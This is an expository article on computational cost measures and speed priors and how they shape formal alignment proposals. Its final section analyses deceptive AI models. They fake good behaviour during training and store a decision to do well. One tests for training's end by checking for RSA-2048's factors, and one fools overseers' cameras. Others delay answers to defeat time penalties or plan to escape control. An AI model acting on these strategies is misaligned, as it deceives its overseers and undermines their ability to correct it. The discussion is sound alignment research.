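# How the choice of computational cost measure changes the conclusions of formal alignment proposals

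## What a computational cost measure is and where alignment theory uses one

A computational cost measure assigns a number to a computation, such as the number of steps it takes, memory cells it fills or logic gates it needs. Computer scientists use these measures to compare algorithms and to classify problems by difficulty. AI alignment researchers use them in formal alignment proposals, which are mathematical plans for building an AI system that does what its designers intend, even once it is capable of doing otherwise. A formal proposal has to specify the cost of computation because a definition that ignores this cost tends to describe an agent that nobody could build. Such a definition also does not distinguish a program that does a task directly from one that reaches the same output through many unnecessary steps.

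Different measures of computational cost can rank the same two programs differently. One program can take fewer steps than another but use more memory, or take fewer steps on one idealised computer and more on the next. If a proposal works only when the safe program also has the lower computational cost, then the choice of measure is part of the proposal, whether or not anyone argued for it.

### Steps, memory, gates and program length

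Counting the steps of a computation requires a definition of a step. A machine model, which is an idealised computer, provides one. The classic model is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. *Turing Machines for Dummies* (van Emde Boas, 2012) gives its simplest version, which has a single tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. At each step the machine reads the symbol under the head, writes a symbol in its place, moves the head by at most one cell and enters its next state. Its running time is the number of steps before it halts, and its memory use is the number of cells the head visits.

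A random-access machine is more like an ordinary computer than a Turing machine is. It has numbered registers, each holding a whole number, and its program can fetch the contents of any register directly by the register's number. A Turing machine has to move its head along the tape to reach the data it needs.

A program's running time varies with its input, so giving it a single number requires summarising over inputs, usually by taking the worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines the running time of a machine M as t_M(n) = max{time_M(x) : |x| = n}, the largest number of steps M takes on any input x of length n, and treats memory the same way. Averaging over inputs instead can rank programs differently. Complexity theorists usually keep only the order of growth. An algorithm takes "order n²" steps if, from some input length on, its step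 count stays below a fixed multiple of n². This ignores constant factors, so an algorithm that needs 2^1000 · n steps counts as linear even though no computer would ever finish running it.

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple logical function (and, or, not) of one or two bits, with wires that run only forwards from inputs to outputs. Circuit size is the number of gates, which measures the total work. Circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures the time taken if all gates work as soon as their inputs are ready. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so an algorithm for inputs of every length corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each length. Every gate operates whatever the input is, so a circuit's worst-case and average costs are the same.

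The description length of a program is the number of bits needed to write it down, regardless of what happens when it runs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the description length of the shortest program that outputs it on some fixed universal machine. A short program can still be slow, since a few lines of code can specify a search that takes centuries. A lookup table of a million precomputed answers is a long program but a fast one.

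### One task on one tape and on two

A textbook task shows how much the machine model matters. The machine must decide whether a string of length n consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones.

The obvious method is to match each 0 with a 1. The machine crosses off the first remaining 0, moves right to the first remaining 1, crosses that off, then moves back and repeats. On one tape, each round trip covers about n cells and there are n/2 trips, so matching takes on the order of n² steps.

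A cleverer method repeatedly halves the number of symbols. The machine first sweeps across the tape to check that no 0 stands to the right of a 1. It then repeats a round of two sweeps for as long as both symbols remain. In the first sweep, it checks whether the total number of remaining symbols is even, and rejects if it is odd. In the second, it crosses off every second 0, beginning with the first, and then every second 1 in the same way. It accepts if both symbols run out together. For example, if the machine starts with 13 zeros and 13 ones, the number of zeros at the start of each round is 13, 6, 3 and 1, which is odd, even, odd, odd. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even, and reading the sequence backwards, gives 1101, the binary numeral for 13. The number of ones can be read off in the same way. The total is even exactly when both counts are odd or both are even, so the evenness check compares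 the two binary numerals digit by digit. Each round halves the number of remaining symbols, so there are at most about log₂ n rounds of order n steps each, or order n log n steps in total. No one-tape machine can improve on that order.

A machine with two tapes can match the 0s with the 1s in order n steps, because it doesn't have to go back and forth between them on a single tape. It copies the 0s onto the second tape, then reads the 1s on the first tape while moving back along the second, crossing off one 0 for each 1.

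For a string of a million symbols, matching on one tape takes roughly 500 billion head moves. Halving takes 19 rounds and 40 sweeps, or about 40 million moves, not counting the trips back to the start. On two tapes, matching needs two sweeps, or about 2 million moves, while halving, if run unchanged, still needs about 40 million. Although the task and the two methods are the same, halving takes far fewer moves than matching on one tape and more on two. This is a ranking reversal, in which two programs or agents swap places when the cost measure changes.

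### Arithmetic steps and digit operations

On a random-access machine, we must also choose how to count arithmetic steps. One convention counts any addition or multiplication as a single step, however large the numbers. In *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, Cook and Reckhow (1973) instead made the time for each instruction depend on the size of the numbers it handles, and they left multiplication out of the instruction set.

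The gap between the two conventions can be exponential. Starting from 2, n squarings produce 2^(2^n), whose binary numeral has 2^n + 1 digits. This takes n arithmetic steps, but writing down the result takes more than 2^n operations on digits. Sixty squarings give a number with over a billion billion binary digits.

The sum of two numbers is at most one digit longer than the larger of them, so t additions on n-digit inputs never produce a number of more than n + t digits, and the whole run takes on the order of t(n + t) digit operations. If t is polynomial in n (at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n²), so is the number of digit operations. Multiplication, however, can double the number of digits at every step. *Recursion schemes, discrete differential equations and characterization of polynomial time computation* (2018) states that, for functions on whole numbers, a polynomial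 number of steps computes exactly the functions computable in polynomial time in the ordinary sense when addition and subtraction count as one step each. It also states that when multiplication and division count as one step each as well, a polynomial number of steps computes exactly the functions computable in polynomial memory.

Juris Hartmanis and Janos Simon showed in 1974 that, if multiplying huge numbers counts as one step, every problem solvable in polynomial memory can be solved in a polynomial number of steps. This is because a number with 2^n digits can store 2^n bits, and one multiplication works on all of them at once. Polynomial memory allows very long computations, since a machine with n binary cells can pass through about 2^n configurations before repeating one. Under this convention, some exhaustive searches count as quick computations, so a penalty on steps would barely affect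 them.

The two counts can also differ in the other direction. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly taking remainders. The number of remainders is at most about five times the number of decimal digits, so the algorithm is fast by any count that measures the input in digits. If the input is instead measured by how many numbers it contains, its size is always two, but the number of arithmetic steps can grow without limit.

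An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the number of numbers in the input and its memory use is polynomial in the number of bits. The memory condition rules out tricks like repeated squaring. Linear programming is the problem of finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method, the older polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, performs more arithmetic operations when the input numbers have more bits. OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm on 24 November 2026, according to Kalai (2026) in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, and it removes the dependence of the number of arithmetic operations on the number of bits.

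Even when we count digit operations, the count for a multiplication depends on the method. Schoolbook long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes order n² digit operations, and Karatsuba's method takes about n^1.585. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a result that lowers this below n log n.

### Polynomial equivalence and the invariance thesis

To handle this variety, complexity theorists call two machine models polynomially equivalent if each can simulate t steps of the other in at most p(t) steps, for some fixed polynomial p. Cees Slot and Peter van Emde Boas showed, for example, that a Turing machine can simulate t steps of a random-access machine in O(t³) steps with only a constant-factor increase in memory. Their more general invariance thesis holds that all "reasonable" machine models can simulate one another with polynomial overhead in time and a constant factor in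 memory. According to van Emde Boas, the usual variants of the Turing machine, with more tapes, more heads or tapes of several dimensions, all satisfy it. Whether the thesis gives any particular measure a deeper justification is a separate question.

If one reasonable machine can solve a problem in a polynomial number of steps, all of them can. This polynomial equivalence lets us say "polynomial time" without naming a machine, but it is too loose to preserve which of two programs is faster. Suppose one program takes 1,000 steps on a random-access machine and another takes 2,000. A cubic overhead allows the first program to need around a billion steps on a Turing machine, while the second might need only a few thousand. It also easily allows a program that takes half as many steps as another on one machine to take the same number on a different machine.

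A less obvious gap appears in the lambda calculus, a machine model that computes by substituting expressions into one another. In *The Weak Call-By-Value λ-Calculus is Reasonable for Both Time and Space*, Forster, Kunze and Roth (2019) study a version in which time is the number of substitutions and memory is the size of the largest expression along the way. They describe a program that takes a number n, builds an expression of size at least order 2^n in about n steps, discards it and returns "true". This cannot happen on a Turing machine, because the head visits at most one new cell per step and so memory cannot grow faster than time.

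The thesis still holds. Forster and colleagues prove that, for computations with a yes-or-no answer, Turing machines and this calculus can simulate each other with polynomial overhead in time and a constant factor in memory. Their Turing machine switches between two strategies. Copying every expression in full keeps memory within a constant factor but can take exponential time. Storing pointers to shared pieces keeps the time polynomial but can increase memory use by a factor of log n. The machine therefore begins by copying, then starts over with pointers once the expressions have grown large enough to leave room for them.

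Translating the wasteful program to a Turing machine and back produces a different program in the calculus, which computes the same answers in polynomial memory. The original program still uses exponential memory. The thesis guarantees that every reasonable machine has some efficient program for the task. It does not settle whether a given program keeps the same resource use, or the same place in a ranking, when the machine changes. That has to be settled for an alignment proposal that favours one program over another with the same outputs.

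### Weight, limit, class and price

A cost measure can enter a formal proposal in four ways:

- Weight: the measure scales a prior probability. A speed prior, for instance, gives a program less weight before any data arrive if the program runs for longer.
- Limit: the measure caps a search. An agent might look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate and give up at a fixed proof length.
- Class: the measure defines which rivals count. A logical inductor, a process that sets prices on mathematical sentences, must withstand every trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time.
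- Price: the measure comes off the agent's utility. A player in a game might lose a little of the payoff for each step of thinking before a move.

These uses are not equally sensitive to the choice of machine. For the earlier string of a million symbols, a prior that divides each program's weight by its running time favors halving over matching by 12,500 to 1 on one tape, but matching over halving by 20 to 1 on two tapes, if the programs have equal description lengths. With a limit of 10 million steps, neither method finishes on one tape, but matching finishes on two. Suppose instead that an agent loses one unit of utility per million steps and gains 30 units for a correct answer. It should compute the answer on two tapes, where matching uses up 2 units, but not on one tape, where even the faster method uses up 40. Only the class "polynomial time" is unaffected here, because it includes both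 methods on both machines. A narrower class, such as everything that runs in order n steps, would include different methods depending on the machine.

The same test applies to any proposal that counts computation. It replaces the cost measure, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether any two programs swap places in the ranking. Switching from steps to memory on one machine leaves the programs unchanged, but switching machines requires deciding which program on the new machine counts as the same program, and a clumsy translation can add costs unrelated to the method. A reversal counts against a proposal only if it puts a program the designers fear ahead of the one they want, or changes what the favoured agent does.

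## Speed priors, which weigh programs by length and running time

A speed prior gives each program a weight that falls as the program gets longer or slower. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in a 2000 report and presented it in a 2002 paper as a tool for predicting data. It modifies a prior that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, which depends only on program length. Alignment researchers later considered similar penalties as a way to make deceptive models less likely.

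### Solomonoff's prior and the invariance theorem

Solomonoff's theory concerns a stream of bits from an unknown source. The task is to predict the next bit from the bits so far. Each hypothesis about the source is a program for a universal Turing machine, which can run the programs of any other machine once it has a description of that machine. A program p of length |p| bits gets the weight 2^(−|p|), so each additional bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

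M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

This is also the chance that the machine's output begins with x if fair coin flips supply its program. To predict the next bit, one compares M(x followed by 0) with M(x followed by 1). After a thousand zeros, for example, a program that prints zeros forever outweighs one that prints a thousand zeros and then a one, because the second program has to store the number 1,000.

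The prior predicts well if the source has a short program. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that if a randomised program of s bits generates the stream, M gives every string at least 2^(−O(s)) times its true probability. The total gap between predicted and true probabilities over the whole stream, measured in bits, is therefore at most of order s, however long the stream runs.

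Program length depends on the machine, but only to a limited extent. Any program for a machine V also runs on a universal machine U if we put an interpreter for V in front of it. The interpreter has a fixed length of c bits, so the shortest program for any string is at most c bits longer on U than on V, a result known as the invariance theorem. An interpreter for U that runs on V likewise adds at most c′ bits. If the description lengths of two strings differ by more than c + c′ bits on one of these machines, the same string has the shorter description on the other.

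The constant can still matter in practice. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that it can be so large that no guarantee for finite data holds on every universal machine. In the long run, Solomonoff's method succeeds even with a terrible choice of machine.

A more serious drawback is that no program can compute M. The prior also ignores running time, so a string that takes longer than the age of the universe to compute can have a high prior probability if its program is short.

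### Levin's Kt and Schmidhuber's phases

Leonid Levin combined the two costs in a measure called Kt:

Kt(x) = the minimum over programs p of |p| + log₂ t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. One more bit of length costs as much as a doubling of the running time.

This rate of exchange comes from a search method. To find a program that solves some problem, we run all programs in parallel, giving each program p a share 2^(−|p|) of the total time. A program that needs t steps finishes once the total reaches 2^(|p|) · t, and the logarithm of this total is |p| + log₂ t. For instance, a 10-bit program that needs about 1,000 steps finishes after about a million steps in all. Levin explained in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026, first published in 1984) that trying candidates in order of increasing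 Kt is the fastest way, up to a constant factor, to solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Schmidhuber turned this search into a prior. His algorithm, FAST, works in phases numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, it runs every program of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Each phase takes a little over twice as many steps as the one before, and Schmidhuber gives phase i the weight 2^(−i):

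S_Fast(x) = Σ over phases i of 2^(−i) · Σ 2^(−|p|), where the inner sum covers the programs that print x in phase i.

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber describes the speed prior as a procedure that starts with a time budget of one step. Whenever the budget runs out, a coin toss decides whether to double it or stop. Whenever the program needs another bit, a toss supplies the bit and the budget halves. Schmidhuber motivates the prior with the postulate that the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute should be at most inversely proportional to t.

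Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a more direct variant, which divides each program's Solomonoff weight by its running time:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

They also showed that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior S_Fast is the sum over programs p of 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x), so it counts length twice. A program first finishes around phase |p| + log₂ t. That phase has weight 2^(−|p|)/t, and the program has a further weight of 2^(−|p|) within it. Later phases run the program again with ever smaller weights, which only doubles its total. One extra bit of length therefore lowers a program's weight as much as a fourfold increase in time under S_Fast, and as much as a twofold increase under S_Kt.

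Both priors satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate, and in both, slow explanations lose influence as the data accumulate. If some program prints the first n bits within f(n) steps, and g grows faster than f, then the share of the total contributed by programs that take at least g(n) steps approaches zero as n grows.

### Prediction errors and computing times

Filan and colleagues gave the first general bounds on how well speed priors predict and how long they take to compute. In the table, a polynomial-time sequence is one that a fixed program can print in polynomial time. A stochastic source is a probability distribution whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can estimate to within a constant factor.

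| | Schmidhuber's S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in n bits of a polynomial-time sequence | order log n | order log n |
| Extra loss over n bits from a stochastic source | no useful bound | at most order √(n log n) |
| Time to approximate the prior, any string | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time to approximate it along a polynomial-time sequence | polynomial | exponential |

The extra loss is the predictor's total loss minus that of an ideal predictor that knows the source's true probabilities. If the loss on each prediction is between 0 and 1 and the ideal predictor's total loss is L, the S_Kt predictor's extra loss is at most 2D + 2√(LD), where D is of order log n. The extra loss is therefore small when the source is nearly predictable.

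The proof uses compression. For any such source with probabilities μ, a decoder can reconstruct x in polynomial time from a code of about log₂(1/μ(x)) bits. S_Kt(x) is therefore at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n and log₂(1/μ(x)). The logarithm of that polynomial, averaged over the source's outputs, is of order log n.

For S_Fast, the doubled length turns μ(x) into μ(x)². If the sequence is deterministic, μ(x) is 1 and squaring it changes nothing. For n fair coin flips, μ(x) is 2^(−n), so squaring adds another n bits to the bound on the loss, which becomes as large as the worst possible loss. Filan and colleagues suspected that the stochastic result is false for S_Fast, but left the question open. A biased coin suggests why it might fail. If heads come up two times in three, the odds are 2 to 1, but the squared probabilities give odds of 4 to 1. A predictor that used the squared probabilities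 would be overconfident, although nobody has shown that S_Fast behaves this way.

Doubling the length helps in computing the prior. After k phases of FAST, the part of S_Fast still missing is at most 2^(−k). For S_Kt, the many long, quick programs left could add up to as much as 1/(k + 1), so the proof needs exponentially more phases to reach the same accuracy.

Neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation that works for every string. If one existed, another polynomial-time program could print, at each step, whichever bit the approximation made less likely. The approximation would then get every bit of a polynomial-time sequence wrong, when it should make only about log n errors on such a sequence. The same argument shows that no polynomial-time predictor can succeed on all polynomial-time sequences, so the result doesn't depend on how a prior trades program length against running time.

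### Later work on stochastic sources

The closest later results replace the weight on running time with a limit. Goldberg and colleagues describe a predictor by Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima for streams that a randomised program of s bits generates within t steps. It uses the outputs that a universal machine produces from random bits within a time limit, giving the machine the distant past as advice and treating the recent past as the text to continue. Treating the whole past as the text to continue could take time exponential in s.

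The predictor runs in time polynomial in s, t and the desired accuracy, but only if some efficient algorithm can estimate time-bounded description length. Hirahara and Nanashima show that such an algorithm exists if NP problems, whose solutions are quick to check, are easy on average. Most cryptographers believe they are not. According to *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), Russell Impagliazzo and Levin proved that efficient prediction of all polynomial-time sources is impossible if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of modern cryptography needs them.

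*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that an easier task remains feasible. A learner sees a stream of items and has to label each one, but doesn't have to predict the items themselves. A fixed rule from a known and suitably limited class determines the labels. The paper gives one algorithm whose share of errors tends to zero for every item source that can run within a fixed polynomial time limit, at a rate that depends on the source's time-bounded description length. None of these results covers Schmidhuber's prior, so they don't settle the question about S_Fast.

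### Why running time is less stable than length

An interpreter adds the same number of bits to every program, but it multiplies running times by a constant or raises them to a power. If the new machine takes c · t steps where the old one took t, the logarithm of the running time grows by log₂ c for every program. If it takes t² steps, the logarithm doubles, so slower programs lose more weight than faster ones.

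Suppose programs A and B both account for the data. A is 100 bits long and runs for 2^40 steps, while B is 130 bits long and runs for 2^20 steps. Each total below is the number of bits by which a program's weight falls, so a lower total means more weight.

| Rule | Running times | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_Kt: length + log₂ time | original | 140 | 150 | A leads by 10 |
| S_Kt | t log₂ t | 145.3 | 154.3 | A leads by 9 |
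| S_Kt | t² | 180 | 170 | B leads by 10 |
| S_Fast: 2 × length + log₂ time | original | 240 | 280 | A leads by 40 |
| S_Fast | t² | 280 | 300 | A leads by 20 |
| S_Fast | t³ | 320 | 320 | tie |

Under S_Kt, A initially has 1,024 times the weight of B. Squaring the running times gives B 1,024 times the weight of A, although the programs and data are the same. Squaring is the overhead to expect when a one-tape machine simulates a multi-tape machine by the standard method. The table omits the interpreter's length because it would add the same amount to both totals.

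With two tapes instead of one, the overhead is much smaller. Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed in 1966 that a two-tape machine can simulate t steps of a machine with any number of tapes in order t log t steps. The extra factor of log t adds log₂ log₂ t bits, about 5.3 for A and 4.3 for B, so A's lead shrinks by exactly one bit. It would shrink by ten bits only if the logarithm of A's running time were 1,024 times the logarithm of B's. With B at 2^20 steps, A would need 2^20,480.

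The size of the overhead therefore determines whether Kt has its own invariance theorem. Levin stated one for storage modification machines, whose memory is a network of nodes with links the program can rearrange. An optimal machine of this kind makes Kt minimal to within an additive constant, but no such constant exists across all polynomially equivalent machines.

A's lead is harder to overturn under S_Fast, which counts length twice. A stays ahead until the running times are raised to more than the third power, compared with 1.5 under S_Kt. Simulating a random-access machine on a Turing machine can cube the running time, which would leave the two programs tied under S_Fast. These overheads are all upper limits, so a change of machine may slow one program more than the other. If the new machine squares A's time but leaves B's unchanged, B wins under S_Kt with a total of 150 against A's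 180, since the lower total wins.

The loss bounds keep the same form under these changes, because the square or cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial and its logarithm is still of order log n. Changing the machine can therefore reverse which explanation of the data has more weight, but it changes only the hidden constants in the guarantee about long-run prediction.

### Steeper penalties and hard cutoffs

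Dividing by t² instead of t has the same effect on the ranking as squaring every running time, so B overtakes A on the original machine as well. Dividing by t^a makes the total |p| + a · log₂ t. When a = 0, the prior is Solomonoff's. As a increases, the weight moves towards longer, faster programs.

Lookup tables are at the far end of this range. *Musings on the Speed Prior* warns that a strong enough penalty on running time favours a program that memorises the data. It gives the example of spheres bouncing in a box, where most spheres hit only their neighbours during training. A short program checks every pair for collisions, while a faster one checks only neighbours and fails once the spheres mix.

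The penalty a needed to favor a lookup table over a shorter, slower program depends on the amount of data. Suppose a 100-bit program takes 2^40 steps to print 1,000 bits, while a table of those bits takes about 1,000 bits and 2^10 steps. The table gets more weight only if a is above 30. If the data fit in 50 bits, a table would get more weight than a 100-bit program even under Solomonoff's prior.

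A penalty on running time can't fully replace the penalty on length. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that running time alone doesn't give a usable probability distribution over Turing machine programs. Infinitely many programs can finish in the same number of steps, such as programs that differ only in parts that never run, so their weights would add up to infinity.

The bounds for S_Kt stay of order log n if the penalty is any fixed power a of running time, but not if it is exponential in running time. Even a prior that predicts nothing, because it treats every bit as a fair coin flip, gives each n-bit string at least 2^(−n) times its true probability.

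A hard cutoff gives a program its full weight 2^(−|p|) if it finishes within T steps and no weight otherwise. With T = 2^30, only B counts. With T = 2^40, both count, and A has about a billion times the weight of B because speed makes no difference below the limit. If a new machine squares all running times, the 2^40 limit excludes A and leaves only B.

This exclusion is permanent, because a program with zero weight stays at zero whatever the data. Under S_Kt, A instead receives a 40-bit penalty for its running time, which it can overcome by predicting the data better than its rivals. *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution* limits both time and memory, and its error bound is accordingly weaker, since it requires some efficient predictor to fit within those limits. Filan and colleagues make a similar comparison between S_Kt and a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk. Vovk's method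 runs in polynomial time, but its user has to fix a polynomial in advance, and it can fail on sources that need a larger one. S_Kt doesn't require this choice but takes far longer to compute.

### Schmidhuber's predictions about the universe

Schmidhuber also applied his prior to physics. In *The New AI* he assumes that a deterministic program computes the entire history of the universe, and that this program is sampled from the speed prior or from a prior that favours fast programs less efficiently. An observer who accepts this should expect several things that conventional physics does not predict.

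Schmidhuber predicts that the probability of the universe lasting 2^n times longer than it already has is at most 2^(−n), so there is at most one chance in eight that it will last eight times longer. He also predicts that true randomness does not exist. On this view, when a neutron decays at an apparently random moment, some fast pseudorandom generator must have fixed that moment, and physicists might be able to find that generator. He further predicts that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because they would require exponentially growing resources. In his Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he allows that machines for simulating quantum systems may work, but not general-purpose ones that could break codes.

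The forecast for the age of the universe depends on the cost measure. It assumes that each period of history takes about equally long to compute. If the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps fell as 1/t² instead of 1/t, the chance of lasting eight times longer would be about 1 in 64 rather than 1 in 8. It would also be about 1 in 64 if the probability still fell as 1/t but the computing time of a history grew with the square of its length. A hard cutoff on computing time would give no reason to expect the universe to end before the limit, but would make it certain to end there. Solomonoff's prior sets no such limit, because a program can run for longer without having longer code.

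*Musings on the Speed Prior* objects that physics looks like the output of a short program rather than a fast one. The equations of the Standard Model, the quantum theory of the known particles and most of their forces, fit on one page, but simulating quantum mechanics is notoriously hard. Physicists know approximations that give nearly the same results much faster, but there is no sign that the universe follows them.

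Tracking the exact state of 1,000 two-state quantum particles by the obvious method means updating 2^1,000 numbers, which incurs a penalty of at least 1,000 bits under either speed prior. Suppose a rival theory switches to a fast approximation for large systems and needs 200 more bits to state. By a rough calculation, Solomonoff's prior favours the exact theory by 200 bits, while S_Kt favours the rival by up to 800 bits and S_Fast by up to 600. Someone who began with a speed prior should therefore have expected experiments on large quantum systems to reveal such approximations.

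*Musings on the Speed Prior* also argues that even if fundamental physics favours short programs, higher-level things such as brains may favour fast ones. Evolution selected them for energy efficiency, and fast computation tends to use less energy. This defends speed priors as a tool for modelling organisms, but not as a claim about the universe as a whole.

The objection also depends on counting the steps of a classical computer. A quantum computer can simulate many quantum systems in polynomial time, and no known classical method can do the same for all of them. A speed prior that counted quantum steps would penalize the exact theory far less, and would give no reason to expect large quantum computers to fail.

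## Does a penalty on running time select against deceptive models?

A deceptive model is a trained system that behaves as wanted in training because it reasons that doing so serves a different goal. Its outputs are the same as an honest model's, but it needs more computation to produce them, because it has to work out both how to do the task and that doing the task well is in its interest. A strong enough penalty on running time might therefore favour the honest model.

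A preference for short programs seems to have the opposite effect. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger explains in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that a short program can specify a powerful optimiser with a simple objective, if nothing limits its computation. Most simple objectives are not what the designers want, but many of these optimisers would still do well in training, because being selected gives them a chance to pursue their own objectives later. The honest model has to store the intended goal, which takes more code but fewer steps than deriving it.

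### The conjecture and the price of a step

Alignment researchers have conjectured that if a set of tasks can be solved without deception, then among all the programs that reach a given level of performance on them, the one that uses the least computation is not deceptive. The conjecture is meant to hold whether computation is measured by the average number of steps over all inputs, the maximum number of steps on any input, the number of gates in a circuit or the circuit's depth. It excludes tasks that require deception because, for example, even the fastest program that wins at poker probably has to bluff.

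Nobody has proved that a penalty on running time selects against deceptive models. The usual argument assumes that for every deceptive program there is an honest one that does the same work on the task without the scheming. The honest program would take fewer steps, but it might not exist if the scheming and the useful work share most of their computation.

The conjecture is also about the single fastest program, whereas a speed prior only shifts weight between programs. Suppose an honest program takes 1,000 steps and a deceptive one takes 1,100 but is 50 bits shorter. A rule that picks the fastest program picks the honest one. S_Kt penalizes only the logarithm of running time, so the extra 100 steps add just 0.14 bits to the deceptive program's penalty, and it keeps an advantage of almost 50 bits. To favor the honest program, the prior would have to divide each program's weight by about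 the 364th power of its running time, or penalize every step by more than half a bit. A fixed penalty per step makes the total penalty exponential in running time, and the guarantees on S_Kt's predictions don't cover a penalty that steep.

### Average steps and maximum steps

Suppose that scheming takes 10 steps each time. The table gives the step counts of three programs on four tasks.

| | Honest | Schemes on every task | Schemes on the three easier tasks |
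|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Task 2 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Task 3 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Task 4 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Maximum | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Average | 55 | 65 | 62.5 |

A penalty on the maximum running time rules out the program that schemes on every task, but it penalizes the program that schemes on only some tasks no more than the honest one. The hardest task sets the maximum, so a program can take up to 80 extra steps on the easiest task without raising its penalty. A penalty on the average removes this slack, because an extra step on any task raises the average. A penalty on circuit depth leaves slack in much the same way as a penalty on the maximum.

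The average also depends on how often each task comes up. If a program schemes only on a task that makes up one in a million of its inputs, its average rises by 0.00001 steps. The honest program is still faster on average, but only by about one part in 5.5 million, and a single act of deception could cause irreversible harm.

One practical way to apply the penalty is to run a network several times on each task, letting it read its own earlier output, and to raise the number of runs until it performs well enough. This penalises the maximum running time, since every task gets as many runs as the hardest one needs. To penalise the average, developers could train a second model to predict how many runs each task requires, or attach output layers partway through the network and penalise late answers. A model that was already deceptive might get around this by leaving some crucial detail until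 last, so that it appeared to need more time.

### Storing a conclusion in memory

These comparisons assume that a model has to repeat its scheming on every task. Hubinger points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a model with memory could store the conclusion of its reasoning and look it up on later tasks. If the reasoning takes 1,000 steps and each lookup takes two, the average over a million tasks is about 2.001 steps per task. Including memory in the cost measure would hardly help, because a conclusion such as "do well in training" takes up very little space.

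*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), an anonymous defence of the speed argument, acknowledges this limitation. If a model can remember things from one training episode to the next, its whole training amounts to one long episode, and the penalty may have no effect. A reader suggested penalising thinking time per chess move or per predicted word instead. A limit on each move would prevent a model from doing all its scheming at once, but the model could still spread the work over moves that need fewer steps than the limit allows.

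Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour to gain power. Carlsmith notes that a deceptive model could store its decision to do well in training instead of working it out each time, but might have to check repeatedly whether it was time to escape human control. He also suggests that further training might fix the stored decision in place and remove the goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be deceptive.

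### Storing the goal or deriving it

The anonymous defence compares three programs. All of them contain a planner and some knowledge of the outside world.

| Program | What else it stores | What it computes on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | the intended goal | a plan for the task |
| Simple deceptive | a very simple goal of its own | a strategy for reaching the outside world, the intended goal, a plan for the task |
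| Fast deceptive | the intended goal, its own goal, a test for whether training is over | the test, a plan for the task |

A deceptive program could test whether training has ended by checking whether anyone has found the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a factoring challenge. Trainers who can't factor the number can't fake this signal. The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so it loses under any weighting of length and time. The simple deceptive program derives the intended goal on every run instead of storing it, which makes it slower than the honest program but possibly shorter. It can beat the honest program only if storing the goal adds more to the total penalty than deriving it on every run.

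The post's author expects storing facts to be penalized less than searching for them, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates for each fact it finds. As evidence, the author cites chess engines, which need exponentially more computing power to make up for lacking a few years' worth of improvements in heuristics. The author treats the exchange rate between length and time as an unknown to be measured.

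Under S_Kt, storing an answer is often penalized more than searching for it. *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (Abram Demski, 2018) reaches a different conclusion. It first considers a search that tries every possibility. Finding a k-bit answer this way takes about 2^k tries, and the logarithm of that is k, so searching is penalized as much as storing the answer. Demski then assumes that any smarter search needs as many extra bits of code as it saves in the logarithm of its time, and concludes that a searching agent gets at most as much weight as a program that contains the answer. Demski calls this assumption "very fake", and even if it held, the two could get equal weight.

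A comment on the post gives a counterexample. A short, fixed program can solve a system of linear equations whose unknowns are all 0 or 1 by eliminating the unknowns one at a time, which takes on the order of n³ steps for n unknowns. With 1,000 unknowns, storing the solution takes 1,000 bits. Deriving it takes about a billion steps, which add 30 bits under S_Kt, plus the length of the program. If each step instead added a fixed number of bits, storing the solution would give the lower total whenever that number was above about a millionth.

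A similar argument applies to a model that can infer the intended goal from its surroundings. If the scheming takes no longer than the task, it at most doubles the running time, which adds at most one bit under S_Kt. The case for storing the goal is therefore much stronger when the penalty is fixed per step than when it is logarithmic in running time.

One reader of the anonymous defence objected that its three programs all rely on a planner that accepts any goal, and that nobody knows how to train one. The author replied that a planner with its goals built in as heuristics would take more space, which should strengthen the argument. The same reader described a model that learns to guard diamonds, discovers that its overseers judge it by camera, and fools the cameras when it can. The author agreed that the argument doesn't cover this case, because the model isn't secretly pursuing an unrelated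 goal.

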